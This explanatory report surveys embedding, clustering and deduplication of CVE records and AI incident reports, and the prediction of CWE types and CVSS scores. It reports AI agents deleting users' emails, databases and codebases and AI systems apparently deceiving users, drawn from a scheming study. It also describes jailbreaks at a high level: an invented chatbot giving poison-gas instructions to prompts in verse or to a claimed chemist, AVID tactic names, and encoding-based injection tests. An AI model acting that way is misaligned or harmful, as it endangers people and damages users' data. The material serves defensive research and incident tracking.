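*VulLink* (Do, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides ready-made embeddings of CVE descriptions, so analysts don't have to compute them. The embeddings come from fastText, a general sentence transformer and a security-specific model called SecBERT. Users can choose vectors of 16 to 768 numbers; shorter vectors hold less detail but are faster to process and take up less storage. At each update, the system embeds only the new descriptions.

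### From 300 numbers to 20

Clustering is slower and can be less accurate when the vectors are long. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most points lie at fairly similar distances from one another, so crowded regions are hard to find.

The simplest remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the records differ most and keeps only the first few. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress each vector into a small number of values and then reconstruct the original from them. If the reconstruction succeeds, those few values must contain most of the information. Stehr and Kim found that the autoencoder worked best among the methods that use no labels. Two other, more elaborate kinds of network did worse than PCA. Twenty values worked notably better than ten, and using more than twenty improved results too little to justify the extra complexity.

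They also trained networks to predict the CVSS answers that analysts had given, then used the values in a narrow inner layer as the embedding. The best of these networks was a small transformer that processed the fastText word vectors in order. Its embeddings emphasise whatever helps to predict severity, so they are useful for grouping flaws by severity. They are less useful for noticing something new, because they may omit differences that CVSS doesn't cover. Training also requires thousands of labelled records, so analysts whose reports lack such labels have to use the unsupervised methods.

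### Four ways to form clusters

Stehr and Kim compared four clustering algorithms.

| Algorithm | How it forms groups | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | Moves a fixed number of centres until each is in the middle of its group | The user must choose the number of groups, and oddly shaped groups get split |
| Ward's method | Starts with every record alone and keeps merging the two groups whose union adds least variance | It can't undo an early bad merge, though it does produce a useful hierarchy |
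| HDBSCAN | Finds crowded regions that persist as the definition of "crowded" changes | Some records end up in no group, and the settings affect how many |
| OPTICS | Orders records so that close neighbours come together, then looks for gaps | The same as HDBSCAN |

K-means and Ward's method assign every record to a cluster, even if its description is too vague to resemble any other. The two density-based methods, HDBSCAN and OPTICS, can leave such a record unclustered.

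HDBSCAN first measures how far each record is from its nearest few neighbours. This "core distance" is short in a crowded region and long for an isolated record. The algorithm then replaces the distance d(a, b) between any two records with

max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

This formula moves isolated records further from the others. HDBSCAN uses the new distances to join all the records into a tree, then removes the links from longest to shortest, splitting the tree into smaller and smaller groups. It keeps the groups that survive over a wide range of distance cut-offs. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) used the same steps to group chatbot conversations, and chose HDBSCAN partly because it doesn't force outliers into a topic.

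HDBSCAN users don't set the number of clusters, but they do set the minimum cluster size, which has a large influence on the results. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of text generated by language models, ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times on 12 topics with different settings. The number of clusters depended on both the minimum size and a second setting that controls how many neighbours the algorithm considers. The number of records left out can also vary between runs. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), five of six runs on 270,929 Reddit texts left out 3,956 of them, and the sixth left out 14,015. Neither study used CVE records, but clustering them with HDBSCAN requires choosing the same settings.

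Density-based methods also work badly in high dimensions, and even 10 or 20 dimensions were too many for Stehr and Kim. So before running HDBSCAN or OPTICS, they halved the number of dimensions again with UMAP, which tries to keep near neighbours together.

### How to score a set of clusters

Stehr and Kim checked their clusters against the CVSS answers, which they considered the most relevant labels for high-level risk assessment. Their three measures, which Rosenberg and Hirschberg introduced in 2007, rely on entropy, the uncertainty about an unknown value in bits. If C is the label of a record picked at random, and a share p of the records has each label, then

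H(C) = −Σ p log₂ p

An evenly split two-way label has an entropy of one bit. H(C|K) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who already knows the record's cluster, K. H(K|C) is the uncertainty about the cluster for someone who knows the label. The measures are

homogeneity h = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

completeness c = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

V-measure = 2hc / (h + c)

Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains only one label. Completeness is 1 if all the records with a given label are in the same cluster. V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low unless both are high.

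Suppose six records have the labels A, A, A, B, B, B, and a program puts them into the clusters {A, A}, {A}, {B, B} and {B}. No cluster mixes labels, so H(C|K) is 0 and homogeneity is 1. The clusters contain 2, 1, 2 and 1 records, so H(K) is about 1.92 bits. Each label has two-thirds of its records in one cluster and a third in another, so H(K|C) is about 0.92 bits. Completeness is therefore 1 − 0.92/1.92, or about 0.52, and V-measure is about 0.69.

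Homogeneity doesn't detect that the program has split each label for no reason, because small clusters easily look pure and a cluster of one record is always pure. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025), which groups malicious programs, notes that its main measure, homogeneity, would be 100% if every sample had its own cluster, even though the result would be useless.

Uneven labels make small clusters look even better. With two equally common labels, pairing records at random gives a homogeneity of about 0.50. If nine records in ten have the same label, it gives about 0.62, because the two records in a pair usually have the same label.

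Leaving records out can raise the score even more. If the six records are clustered as {A, A, B} and {A, B, B}, all three measures are about 0.08. If the algorithm instead labels the mismatched record in each cluster as noise, and the researcher scores only the other four, the clusters are {A, A} and {B, B} and all three measures are 1.

### What Stehr and Kim found

The figures below are for the autoencoder's 20-number embeddings and seven of the eight CVSS version 3 metrics. Each cell gives homogeneity, completeness and V-measure in that order.

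| CVSS metric | Ward's method | OPTICS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector | 0.75 / 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.86 / 0.08 / 0.15 |
| Attack Complexity | 0.69 / 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Privileges Required | 0.67 / 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.80 / 0.08 / 0.15 |
| User Interaction | 0.76 / 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.08 / 0.14 |
| Scope | 0.79 / 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.88 / 0.05 / 0.10 |
| Confidentiality | 0.73 / 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.84 / 0.11 / 0.19 |
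| Integrity | 0.74 / 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.85 / 0.11 / 0.20 |

The completeness figures are very low, mostly because there are so many clusters. Stehr and Kim typically asked for several thousand, to get a detailed picture, but a CVSS metric has at most four possible values, so hundreds of clusters must share the value "Network".

Completeness can never exceed H(C)/H(K), which left little room for a better score. If a label has one bit of entropy and there are 4,000 clusters of equal size, H(K) is about 12 bits, so completeness can't exceed about 0.08 and V-measure can't exceed about 0.15, however good the clusters are. OPTICS reached those same figures for Attack Vector. Giving each of 150,000 records its own cluster would score about 0.06 and 0.11. V-measure is therefore a weak guide to the quality of these clusters. Stehr and Kim say that they use the measures mainly to compare methods, and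 that they accepted low completeness to get high homogeneity.

Homogeneity is more informative here. If the clusters have about 30 records each, random grouping would give a homogeneity of about 0.02 for an evenly split two-way label, so 0.86 can't be luck unless most of the clusters are tiny. Records in the same cluster usually have the same attack vector. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because vendors often publish several nearly identical descriptions at once.

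OPTICS scored better than Ward's method on every metric in the table, and K-means did about as well as Ward's method. Stehr and Kim suggest that density-based methods such as OPTICS cope better with noise and can find groups of any shape. But OPTICS may leave out the records that are hardest to place, which could raise its score without improving the groups. Stehr and Kim don't report how many records it left out or how they counted them, so it is unclear how much of its advantage is real.

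The transformer's embeddings, which were trained on labels, did slightly better than the autoencoder's. With OPTICS, homogeneity for Integrity was 0.90 for the transformer and 0.85 for the autoencoder, but V-measure rose by no more than 0.01 on any of the seven metrics. The comparison also favours the transformer, because it was trained on version 2 labels and tested on version 3 labels, which cover many of the same properties. Because the difference is so small, the autoencoder seems a reasonable choice even for someone who has labels.

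### What else the clusters follow

A CVE description's embedding depends on the type of mistake it describes, but also on product names, the vendor's habitual phrasing and the technical vocabulary of the time when it was written.

When Stehr and Kim coloured a map of the records by year of publication, records from the same year were often close together. They attribute this partly to technologies and attacks that were common at the same time. Within 2020, they also saw a slight tendency for similar records to appear on the same day, often because related vulnerabilities are published in small batches. A tight cluster may therefore represent a new kind of attack, or it may only contain records from one company's monthly security bulletin.

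Tracking clusters over time can also be useful. Stehr and Kim counted the records in each cluster by year. A cluster about certain kinds of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, had shrunk until it seemed to vanish. Another, about running code remotely with the help of an application, was still active and possibly growing.

Stehr and Kim note that CVE descriptions contain little detail, so two records may look alike only because both leave out the part that differs, and that the expert labels are often incomplete. Because the field changes, they recommend retraining every stage regularly, but they didn't measure how quickly the results get worse. They tested on a held-out 10% of the records, which came from the same years as the rest. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026) warns that randomly splitting old records often puts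 very similar ones in both the training and test sets, which inflates a classifier's results. A model fitted to records up to 2020 has seen few descriptions, if any, of prompt injection in an email assistant.

### Linking attacks to CVE records

Embeddings can also connect different kinds of text. Security companies often describe what an attacker did before anyone has identified the vulnerability the attacker used. Othman tested whether a sentence transformer could find the relevant CVE records from such a description.

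The attack descriptions came from ATT&CK and CAPEC, two catalogues that MITRE maintains. ATT&CK describes attackers' behaviour at three levels: tactics (goals, such as getting into a network), techniques (methods, such as phishing) and procedures (particular cases). CAPEC describes general patterns of attack. ATT&CK has no direct links to CVE records, so Othman followed a chain from technique to CAPEC pattern to CWE type, and then to the CVE records given as examples on the CWE page. This connected 100 of the 625 techniques and subtechniques to 610 CVE records.

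Othman fine-tuned each of the 14 models on these links, using 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model then embedded an attack description and ranked all CVE records by their cosine similarity to it. Any record above a threshold counted as a predicted link. Tests on 50 techniques with links and 50 without suggested a threshold of 58%, which balanced missed links against false alarms.

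The best combination was the model multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 with descriptions of techniques. It had a precision of 84.0% and a recall of 94.7%, which gives an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 89.0. But the scoring was lenient. A technique counted as a success if at least one predicted CVE record was among its known links, even if dozens of others were wrong. If a technique had known links and every prediction was wrong, it counted as neither a success nor an error.

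The largest model, based on Google's T5, had an F1 score of 88.0 on tactics, with 100% recall and 78.6% precision. That precision equals the share of tactics with known links (11 of 14), so a program that returned the entire CVE list for every tactic would get the same score. On techniques, two models had identical results, with 100% recall, 66.5% precision and an F1 score of 79.9. A program that returned everything would probably score the same, so the winning 89.0 is about nine points better than a method that makes no selection.

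Stricter measures give a better idea of the best model's performance. On average, it found 56% of a technique's known CVE records, and 61% of its predictions were among the known links. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of records both predicted and known divided by the number either predicted or known, averaged 40%. The model did much better on some techniques, such as stealing web session cookies. It predicted 150 records for that technique, including 124 of the 125 known links, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 82%.

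The known links aren't fully reliable either. Othman's example chain starts with a technique in which attackers change the list of folders where a computer looks for programs, and ends at CVE-2022-4826, a cross-site scripting bug in a WordPress plugin that displays tooltips. The two have almost nothing in common, so a good model should not connect them, but it would be scored as wrong for missing the link.

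MITRE's catalogues are also missing links. The model predicted 434 links that they didn't contain, and after two rounds of manual review Othman accepted 275 of them, across 60 techniques. For a technique about taking data from shared network drives, MITRE later added several of the predicted records independently. This is probably the study's most useful result, because a person can check 434 suggestions but not the millions of possible pairs.

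Othman then tried the model on 100 articles from the news site SecurityWeek and took the 20 closest CVE records for each. Manual review found 1,418 of the 2,000 predictions (about 71%) relevant. A prediction counted as relevant if the CVE description matched the article's description in meaning, which doesn't show that the attackers used that vulnerability. For 57 articles, the predictions included at least one CVE record that the article named. Between 78% and 81% of the predictions passed each of three automatic checks, but the checks relied on similarity scores and the same threshold, so they add little independent support.

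### Choosing an embedding model

Choosing a model trained on security texts doesn't always help. *SMSI* (Radaideh and Khreis, 2026), a course project at the University of Ottawa, tested several models in the opposite direction, from a CVE description to the right ATT&CK technique. The test used 45 records of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

| Model | Correct technique among the first ten |
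| --- | --- |
| TF-IDF | 7 of 45 |
| SecureBERT, trained on security texts | 4 of 45 |
| SecureBERT, trained further on this task | 10 of 45 |
| ATTACK-BERT, trained on security texts | 16 of 45 |
| ATTACK-BERT, trained further on this task | 12 of 45 |
| MiniLM, a small general sentence transformer | 26 of 45 |

A likely reason for SecureBERT's poor result is that it learned to fill in missing words. That teaches a model vocabulary but doesn't directly teach it to place texts of similar meaning close together, as sentence transformers learn to do. The ranking is uncertain because it's based on only 45 records. It also depends on the task, since SecureBERT came first when Radaideh and Khreis matched attack techniques with recommended security controls.

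In the same project, a general language model, Gemma-4 26B, picked techniques from a list of 214 names. It put a correct technique first for 51.8% of 419 records, while MiniLM did so for 5 of 45 (11%). The test sets differ, but the gap is large. Asking a language model seems better than comparing embeddings when the possible answers fit into a prompt. Several hundred thousand CVE records won't fit, so searching all of them still requires embeddings or keywords to narrow the list.

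Aghaei, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *SecureBERT 2.0*, recommend balancing speed and accuracy by using a bi-encoder to find a few candidate matches and a cross-encoder to rank them. Both are versions of their newer security model, which they trained on more than 13 billion tokens of text. The bi-encoder embeds each text separately, so a program can store the vectors and search them quickly. The cross-encoder processes two texts together and scores how well they match more accurately, but it has to run once for every pair, so comparing each of 150,000 records with every other would take about 11 billion runs.

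The text that goes into the model can matter as much as the model. *GraftyVul* (2026) compared embeddings of program code with embeddings of written summaries of that code. Embeddings of code tend to group programs by language and syntax. The study measured how often two examples with the same CWE type were closer together than two with different types. Guessing would score 0.5. On PyVul, a dataset of mostly Python code, embeddings of code scored 0.624 and embeddings of summaries scored 0.761.

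### What an analyst gains

The most immediate use of embeddings is finding similar records. Someone who receives the PhotoShelf report can embed its description and read the twenty nearest records, which may reveal a known bug in a component that PhotoShelf shares with other programs. Embeddings are less reliable for matching exact names, since CVE-2024-5022 and CVE-2024-5023 have almost the same vector.

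Keyword search makes up for this weakness in embedding search. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave a language model 466 true-or-false questions about CVE records. It answered 59.2% correctly on its own and 57.6% when given texts found by embedding search alone. Adding keyword search raised the figure to 62.5%, and giving priority to texts with the exact CVE identifier raised it to 72.7%.

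Embeddings can also place a new record among similar ones before anyone has labelled it, which matters more now that the NVD doesn't routinely enrich most records. If 18 of the 20 nearest neighbours are labelled SQL injection, that label is a good first guess for the new record. Training a classifier is a more systematic way to predict labels, but an analyst can read the neighbours and see why the program made its suggestion.

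A record whose label differs from its neighbours' may be mislabelled, and wrong labels are common enough to make this worth checking. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, built an AI system that compares a record's CWE type with the vulnerable code and the fix, and ran it on 15,556 records for open-source software. Only 49.7% of the NVD's labels matched exactly. Most of the others were defensible, because CWE types overlap, but the system classified 3.6% as inconsistent with the evidence. Manual review confirmed 434 wrong labels.

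Comparing a record with its nearest neighbours would catch some wrong labels. CVE-2026-26014 concerns encryption software that may reuse a number that must be different every time. Its NVD label is "exposure of sensitive information", which is a consequence of the mistake. Because the description mentions the reused number, the record's nearest neighbours should include some with the correct type, CWE-323, and its label would differ from theirs.

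The method fails when the description itself is wrong. Nong and colleagues cite a record that describes writing past the end of a block of memory, although the fix shows that the program only read past it. An embedding of that description would put the record among others about writing. Its wrong label would match theirs, so someone has to look at the code to find the mistake.

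## Grouping AI reports that describe the same incident or flaw

An embedding model gives one similarity score for two reports. But a database editor may want to know whether both reports describe the same event, the same flaw in the same system, or the same kind of flaw in different systems. These three questions can have different answers for the same pair, so one score can't answer them all.

### Same event, same flaw or same kind of flaw

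Suppose a database receives four short reports about Tern 2, the invented chatbot, and a rival called Heron 5.

| Report | Source | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Teacher's post, 4 March | Tern 2 gave my pupil instructions for poison gas when he asked in verse |
| B | Local newspaper, 6 March | School bans chatbot after boy gets toxic recipe by rhyming |
| C | Another teacher's post, 20 March | Tern 2 gave my pupil instructions for poison gas when he claimed to be a chemist |
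| D | Researcher's report, 2 April | Heron 5 answers weapons questions written as poems |

A and B describe the same event, although they share no words and B doesn't name the product. A and C start with the same eleven words and name the same product, but they involve different pupils and different ways around the safety training. A and D describe the same kind of flaw in two companies' models. The earlier test record, in which a poem worked on Tern 2 in 7 of 20 trials, describes the same flaw as A but is unrelated to the school.

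| Pair | Same event? | Same flaw in the same system? | Same kind of flaw? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and the Tern 2 test record | No | Yes | Yes |
| A and D | No | No | Yes |
| A and C | No | Probably not | Only if all jailbreaks count as one kind |

A program that counts shared words would rank C closest to A. A sentence transformer should do better with B and D, because it places "verse" near "rhyming" and "poems", but it might still rank C first.

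The right grouping depends on who will use it. A regulator counting harmful events should count A and B as one event and C as another. Tern 2's developer would group A, B and the test record, because one fix might deal with all three. Someone building a filter for requests in verse would add D to that group.

Software has workable tests for whether two reports concern the same flaw. One is the CVE rule about whether the vendor can fix each problem separately. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, produce many duplicates, and the location of the crash helps sort them. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a system that treats two crashes as duplicates if they happen at the same line of the same source file. If the lines differ, three language models compare the crash reports, and two must agree that the reports are duplicates. In *GPTrace*,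 Herter and Açilan (2025) instead embedded the data from each crash and clustered the embeddings. They could check the clusters because they had 50 correct labels for more than 300,000 crashing inputs.

A jailbreak has no crash location by which to group reports. The CVE test of whether two flaws can be fixed separately is also hard to apply to reports A and C, because no one knows in advance whether training Tern 2 to refuse requests in verse would also stop it from accepting a user's claim to be a chemist.

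It can be unclear whether reports describe one incident or several. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The same system may also fail repeatedly in the same way, and reports of crashes involving one car model often lack the technical details needed to tell the crashes apart. For such cases, the database's editors proposed the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes and AI systems as a known one and similar harms, which is close to "same flaw in the same system". Any accuracy figure for grouping incidents therefore partly measures agreement with choices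 that editors could reasonably have made differently.

### Suggesting a known incident for a new report

Editors of the AI Incident Database read each new report and link it to an incident by hand. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could suggest the right incident, using 3,805 reports that editors had linked to 815 incidents. The program embedded the title and description of each report and each incident, then ranked the incidents by cosine similarity to the report. They trained it on three-quarters of the data and tested it on 475 reports.

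| Method | Correct incident among the first three |
| --- | --- |
| BM25, a standard way of ranking texts by keywords | 58.4% |
| BM25 with extra search text from a language model | 70.4% |
| Two cross-encoders | 51.3% and 66.6% |
| Three sentence transformers | 97.4% to 98.2% |

The best model was a small version of MiniLM. It reached 77.2% with titles alone, so a report's title doesn't always contain most of its useful detail. Description length made little difference. The cross-encoders' poor results are surprising because such models are usually more accurate.

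The 98.2% probably overstates how well the program would do in daily use. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the program never had to recognise a new event. The program would return three candidates for a new event too, and Russo and colleagues didn't test a cut-off for rejecting them all. The incident descriptions can also closely resemble the reports. In the paper's example, about a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent, the incident's description is almost the same as the first sentence of one of its reports.

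More training data helped, but not steadily. In a separate test, accuracy was 92.1% with 571 training reports, 88.3% with 1,713 and 95.3% with 2,855. A tool like this seems good enough to give an editor three suggestions, since the editor can reject all of them.

### From 895 posts to 698 incidents

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts on X in which people showed AI systems apparently deceiving users or acting against their wishes. A language model scored the posts for strength of evidence, and 895 from October 2025 to March 2026 scored high enough to count. To see whether such incidents were becoming more common, the researchers had to remove duplicates without a list of known incidents to match the posts against.

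They did this in three stages:

1. A program compared summaries of the posts by TF-IDF and grouped those with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.45. This produced 809 groups.
2. The program merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts fell within 60 days and had an average similarity of at least 0.15. This left 690 groups.
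3. A review of every group with three or more posts led to one merger and two splits, which brought the total to 698.

The second stage can link posts with very different wording, but only if both name the product. It would have missed the link between reports A and B.

The largest group had 112 posts about one event, in which the AI agent OpenClaw deleted emails. Without grouping, that event would have made up an eighth of the total. Another group had six posts about Claude deleting data, but the review found that they described six unrelated events, including the loss of an app's folder, a database and several user accounts. The program had merged them through a chain of matches. If post 1 matches post 2 and post 2 matches post 3, the program groups all three, even if posts 1 and 3 have little in common and are more than 60 days apart.

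The review probably split one group too far when it turned five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents. The paper describes two of the posts as being about the same deleted database, two as being about the same wiped codebase, and the fifth as a round-up of several AI agents. The paper calls this stage manual, but its software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 for "Manual review", so a language model seems to have done at least some of it.

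Nobody reviewed the groups of two reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect few errors there but didn't measure the rate. They found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, and a handful of wrong merges or splits wouldn't change that ratio much. The same errors would matter more in a count of how often one product had deleted data.

### Why half the matches can be wrong

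The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of reports. A database with n reports has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 reports make 499,500 pairs. Suppose 500 of these are true duplicates, and a program finds all of them but also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other 499,000 pairs. It then makes 499 wrong matches, so about half of the pairs it flags are wrong.

With 10,000 reports there are about 50 million pairs. If the false-match rate stays at 0.1%, the program will wrongly match about 50,000 of them. If the number of true duplicate pairs grows to 5,000, only 9% of the flagged pairs will be correct. To keep half of the flagged pairs correct, the false-match rate has to fall tenfold each time the database grows tenfold.

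If the program compares each of the 1,000 reports only with its 20 nearest neighbours, it has at most 20,000 pairs to judge. But these pairs look the most alike, so it will make mistakes on a larger share of them than it would among all pairs.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 reports of AI incidents, mostly from news sources. A language model extracted details from each report, such as the AI system, the people or companies involved, the cause and the outcome. The program embedded the full text and the extracted details separately and, for each report, found the 150 nearest reports by each embedding. A small neural network was then used to predict whether each candidate pair described the same incident, based on whether the two reports agreed on seven categories, such as the type of harm, and how similar they were in ten text fields, such as the name of the system.

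The network learned from reports that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had already grouped. For every pair of reports about the same incident, the training data included three pairs of similar-looking reports about different incidents.

In a test on 244,489 pairs, the network found 82.2% of the duplicate pairs, but only 50.6% of its matches were correct. Its accuracy was 96.3%, but a program that answered "different" every time would have had an accuracy of 96.2%, because only about 9,200 of the pairs were duplicates. The network wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, the 20,000 candidate pairs in the example would produce about 600 wrong matches.

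The method for turning matches into groups then matters a great deal. In an early experiment, Zhang and colleagues merged reports through chains, so that if A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one group. One group grew to more than 260,000 reports, nearly the size of the final collection. Relatively few wrong matches can cause this. In a random network, a large connected group starts to form once there is about one link for every two items, so 499 wrong matches among 1,000 reports are about enough to start one, even without the correct matches.

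So they switched to a stricter rule called complete linkage, in which a report can join a group only if the network has matched it with every report already there. This prevents a single wrong match from joining two large incidents. In the test, the rule produced 476 groups for 351 real incidents. They paired each incident with at most one group and measured the overlap with an F1 score, which averaged 0.895. The rule split some incidents into several groups, but the result was much more reliable than the individual matches. For the whole collection, the rule produced 54,386 groups, of which 16,197 had only one report.

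However, the test used only reports from the two incident databases. About two-thirds of the full collection came from a commercial archive of Chinese news, where the error rate could be quite different.

Counting correct pairs also gives famous events too much weight. The 112 posts about OpenClaw form 6,216 pairs, so a program could score well by grouping those posts correctly, even if it got most small events wrong. The F1 test avoids this by scoring each incident once.

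### Missed merges and wrong merges

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to investors. It combines records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports automatically. For the comparison, an incident that appeared in all three databases had to count only once.

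They first joined records that shared an incident identifier or the web address of an article. A program then formed candidate groups from records dated within 45 days of each other with a TF-IDF similarity of at least 0.2. This low threshold put many unrelated records in the same candidate group. A language model then read the titles, dates and summaries in each group and divided the records into incidents, 9,001 in total.

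Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records separate if it was unsure, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but a wrong merge "erases an incident". To protect editors' earlier decisions, they also didn't let the model merge records that editors had entered separately while it was dividing a group. The model had to judge each such pair individually. If it answered "same", two more runs judged the pair without seeing that answer, and the majority of the three runs decided.

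This preference makes sense for a public count. An editor who notices a duplicate can merge it later, but a wrong merge leaves only one entry and little reason to look for the missing one. In a flaw database, a wrong merge could also leave a flaw unfixed, which is worse than a bad count. If an editor merged reports A and C, Tern 2's developer might train the model to refuse requests in verse, retest it with poems and close the entry. The trick of claiming to be a chemist would still work, but no open report would describe it.

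Missed merges also cause problems. If the developer received 112 separate reports about verse, staff would spend hours reading the same complaint, and the flaw might seem more widespread than it is. Someone sorting an inbox may therefore prefer looser matching than someone counting incidents. Keeping each report separate and linking it to a group, as AVID's structure allows, makes both wrong merges and missed merges easier to undo.

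It is not clear how often the language model grouped records correctly. Allmendinger and colleagues report close agreement between a model and a human coder, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 would be perfect agreement), but that figure measures agreement on labels such as the kind of harm, not on the grouping.

The studies that built groups from scratch all followed roughly the same procedure. They first found candidate matches by comparing the texts with embeddings or TF-IDF, which takes little compute. They then applied a stricter comparison of what happened, which product was involved and, in most cases, when it happened. People have limited time, so they should check the largest groups first, where chains of matches do the most damage and one wrong decision affects the most reports.

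### Templates and attacks that work on many models

No published study appears to have clustered the reports in AVID or a similar flaw database, so the results for incidents are only indirect evidence about flaws. A news story about an incident usually gives a date, a place and the names of those involved, which help identify duplicates, but a report that a poem gets past a model's safety training may have none of these details except the model's name.

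Some of the clues that work for grouping incident reports would produce the wrong groups for flaw reports. AVID lists 88 garak reports on Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 and 88 from the same tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and all 176 titles follow garak's template. Someone looking for the same weakness in both models would want 88 pairs, each containing the two reports from one test. But two titles about the same model are more alike than two about the same test, because they differ only in the test's name rather than in both the model and the developer. A program that compared titles would therefore tend to make one large group for each model. Those two groups would contain 7,656 pairs, including none of the 88 wanted.

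Checking the product and date would make this worse. All the Kimi reports are dated 20 February 2026, and all the gpt-oss-20b reports are dated 10 March. A shared date suggests a shared event when reports describe incidents, but here it probably shows only that someone ran or uploaded the tests as a batch.

A simple way to handle reports written from a template is to sort them by the model and test name in their titles, which needs no embeddings. The test names also include a family, so "encoding.InjectMorse" and "encoding.InjectROT13" both belong to a family of attacks that disguise text in a code. An editor could group the reports by test, family or model, but the titles don't give the results, so the editor would still have to open the reports to find out whether both models failed.

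AVID's list of jailbreaks is harder to sort. Most of the titles begin "Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via", without naming a product, and most of the reports have the same date, which leaves only the name of the tactic to tell them apart. "Story Teller" and "Screenplay Deception" may be versions of the same tactic, and "Chemist's Essay" and "Chemist Code Language" may have little in common besides the word "Chemist". Comparing the prompts would work better than comparing the titles.

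Similar wording sometimes indicates that reports describe related flaws. For example, five AVID reports describe code execution through "MCP configuration" in coding tools from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Zed and the Eclipse project. MCP is a standard for connecting AI applications to other software. These look like the same kind of flaw in five products, and an embedding would probably put the reports close together. Each vendor would still need its own entry, because each has its own code to fix.

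Reports with identical titles may still describe different flaws. Two AVID reports about a cross-site scripting bug in OpenClaw have the same title but different CVE identifiers, CVE-2026-27009 and CVE-2026-27485. Either there are two similar bugs or somebody copied the wrong title, and an editor has to check the linked records to find out which.

Duplicates may also become more common. If reporters use the FLARE-AI form of Longpre and colleagues to send one report to many recipients, anyone who later combines the recipients' databases could find several copies. These are trivial to match if they all keep a common identifier. Reports rewritten by language models are harder to match. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how models can present old software vulnerabilities as new discoveries, including ones that developers quietly fixed years earlier. Because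 the wording is new, an editor would have to compare the technical details to recognize the duplicate.

Testing any of these methods on AI flaws requires reports that people have already grouped, and AVID can supply few of them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerability entries from 2022 and 2023 but only eight reports from those years, and AVID has added no vulnerability entries since. Researchers would have to label pairs of reports themselves. They should include pairs that look alike as well as random ones, because almost any method can tell a poem jailbreak from an SQL injection. For each pair, the labellers should record separately whether the reports describe the same event, the same flaw and the same kind of flaw. A program that matches two different flaws of the same kind would then get credit for recognizing the kind but not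 for finding a duplicate.

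## Predicting weakness type and severity from CVE descriptions

Unlike AI flaw reports, hundreds of thousands of CVE descriptions have expert labels, so researchers can train a model on some of these labels and measure how well it predicts the rest.

The input is a short description like PhotoShelf's. The output is a CWE type and answers to the eight CVSS questions. The CVSS formula then calculates the score from those answers.

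### A word count and a small language model

In October 2026, Dixit and colleagues at Stanford University compared a simple method with a more elaborate one. The simple method uses TF-IDF to turn each description into up to 50,000 numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase. A logistic regression classifier then learns how much weight each word or phrase gives to each possible answer, adds up the weights for those it finds and picks the answer with the highest total. For example, the word "logged-in" in PhotoShelf's description should add weight to the answer Low for Privileges Required. Each CVSS question has its own classifier, and so does the CWE type. Training and testing all the TF-IDF models took nine minutes.

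The other method uses Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft language model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned it in two and a half hours with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones, in this case about 0.3% of the total. The model reads a description and writes the eight answers, then the CWE type, the score and finally the severity level.

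Both methods learned from 40,436 records from 2022 and 2023. The test used all 36,325 usable records from 2024. This count excludes records whose CWE type the NVD listed only as "other" or unknown.

| Measure | TF-IDF with logistic regression | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct severity level | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| Correct CWE type | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| All eight CVSS answers correct | 44.1% | 48.8% |
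| Mean absolute error of the score | 0.94 points | 0.85 points |

Both methods beat the 48.6% accuracy on severity level that a program would get by always answering "Medium". The language model's lead is small, though too consistent to be chance. Much of the useful information is in individual words. For example, both methods label cross-site scripting and SQL injection almost perfectly because the descriptions usually name them.

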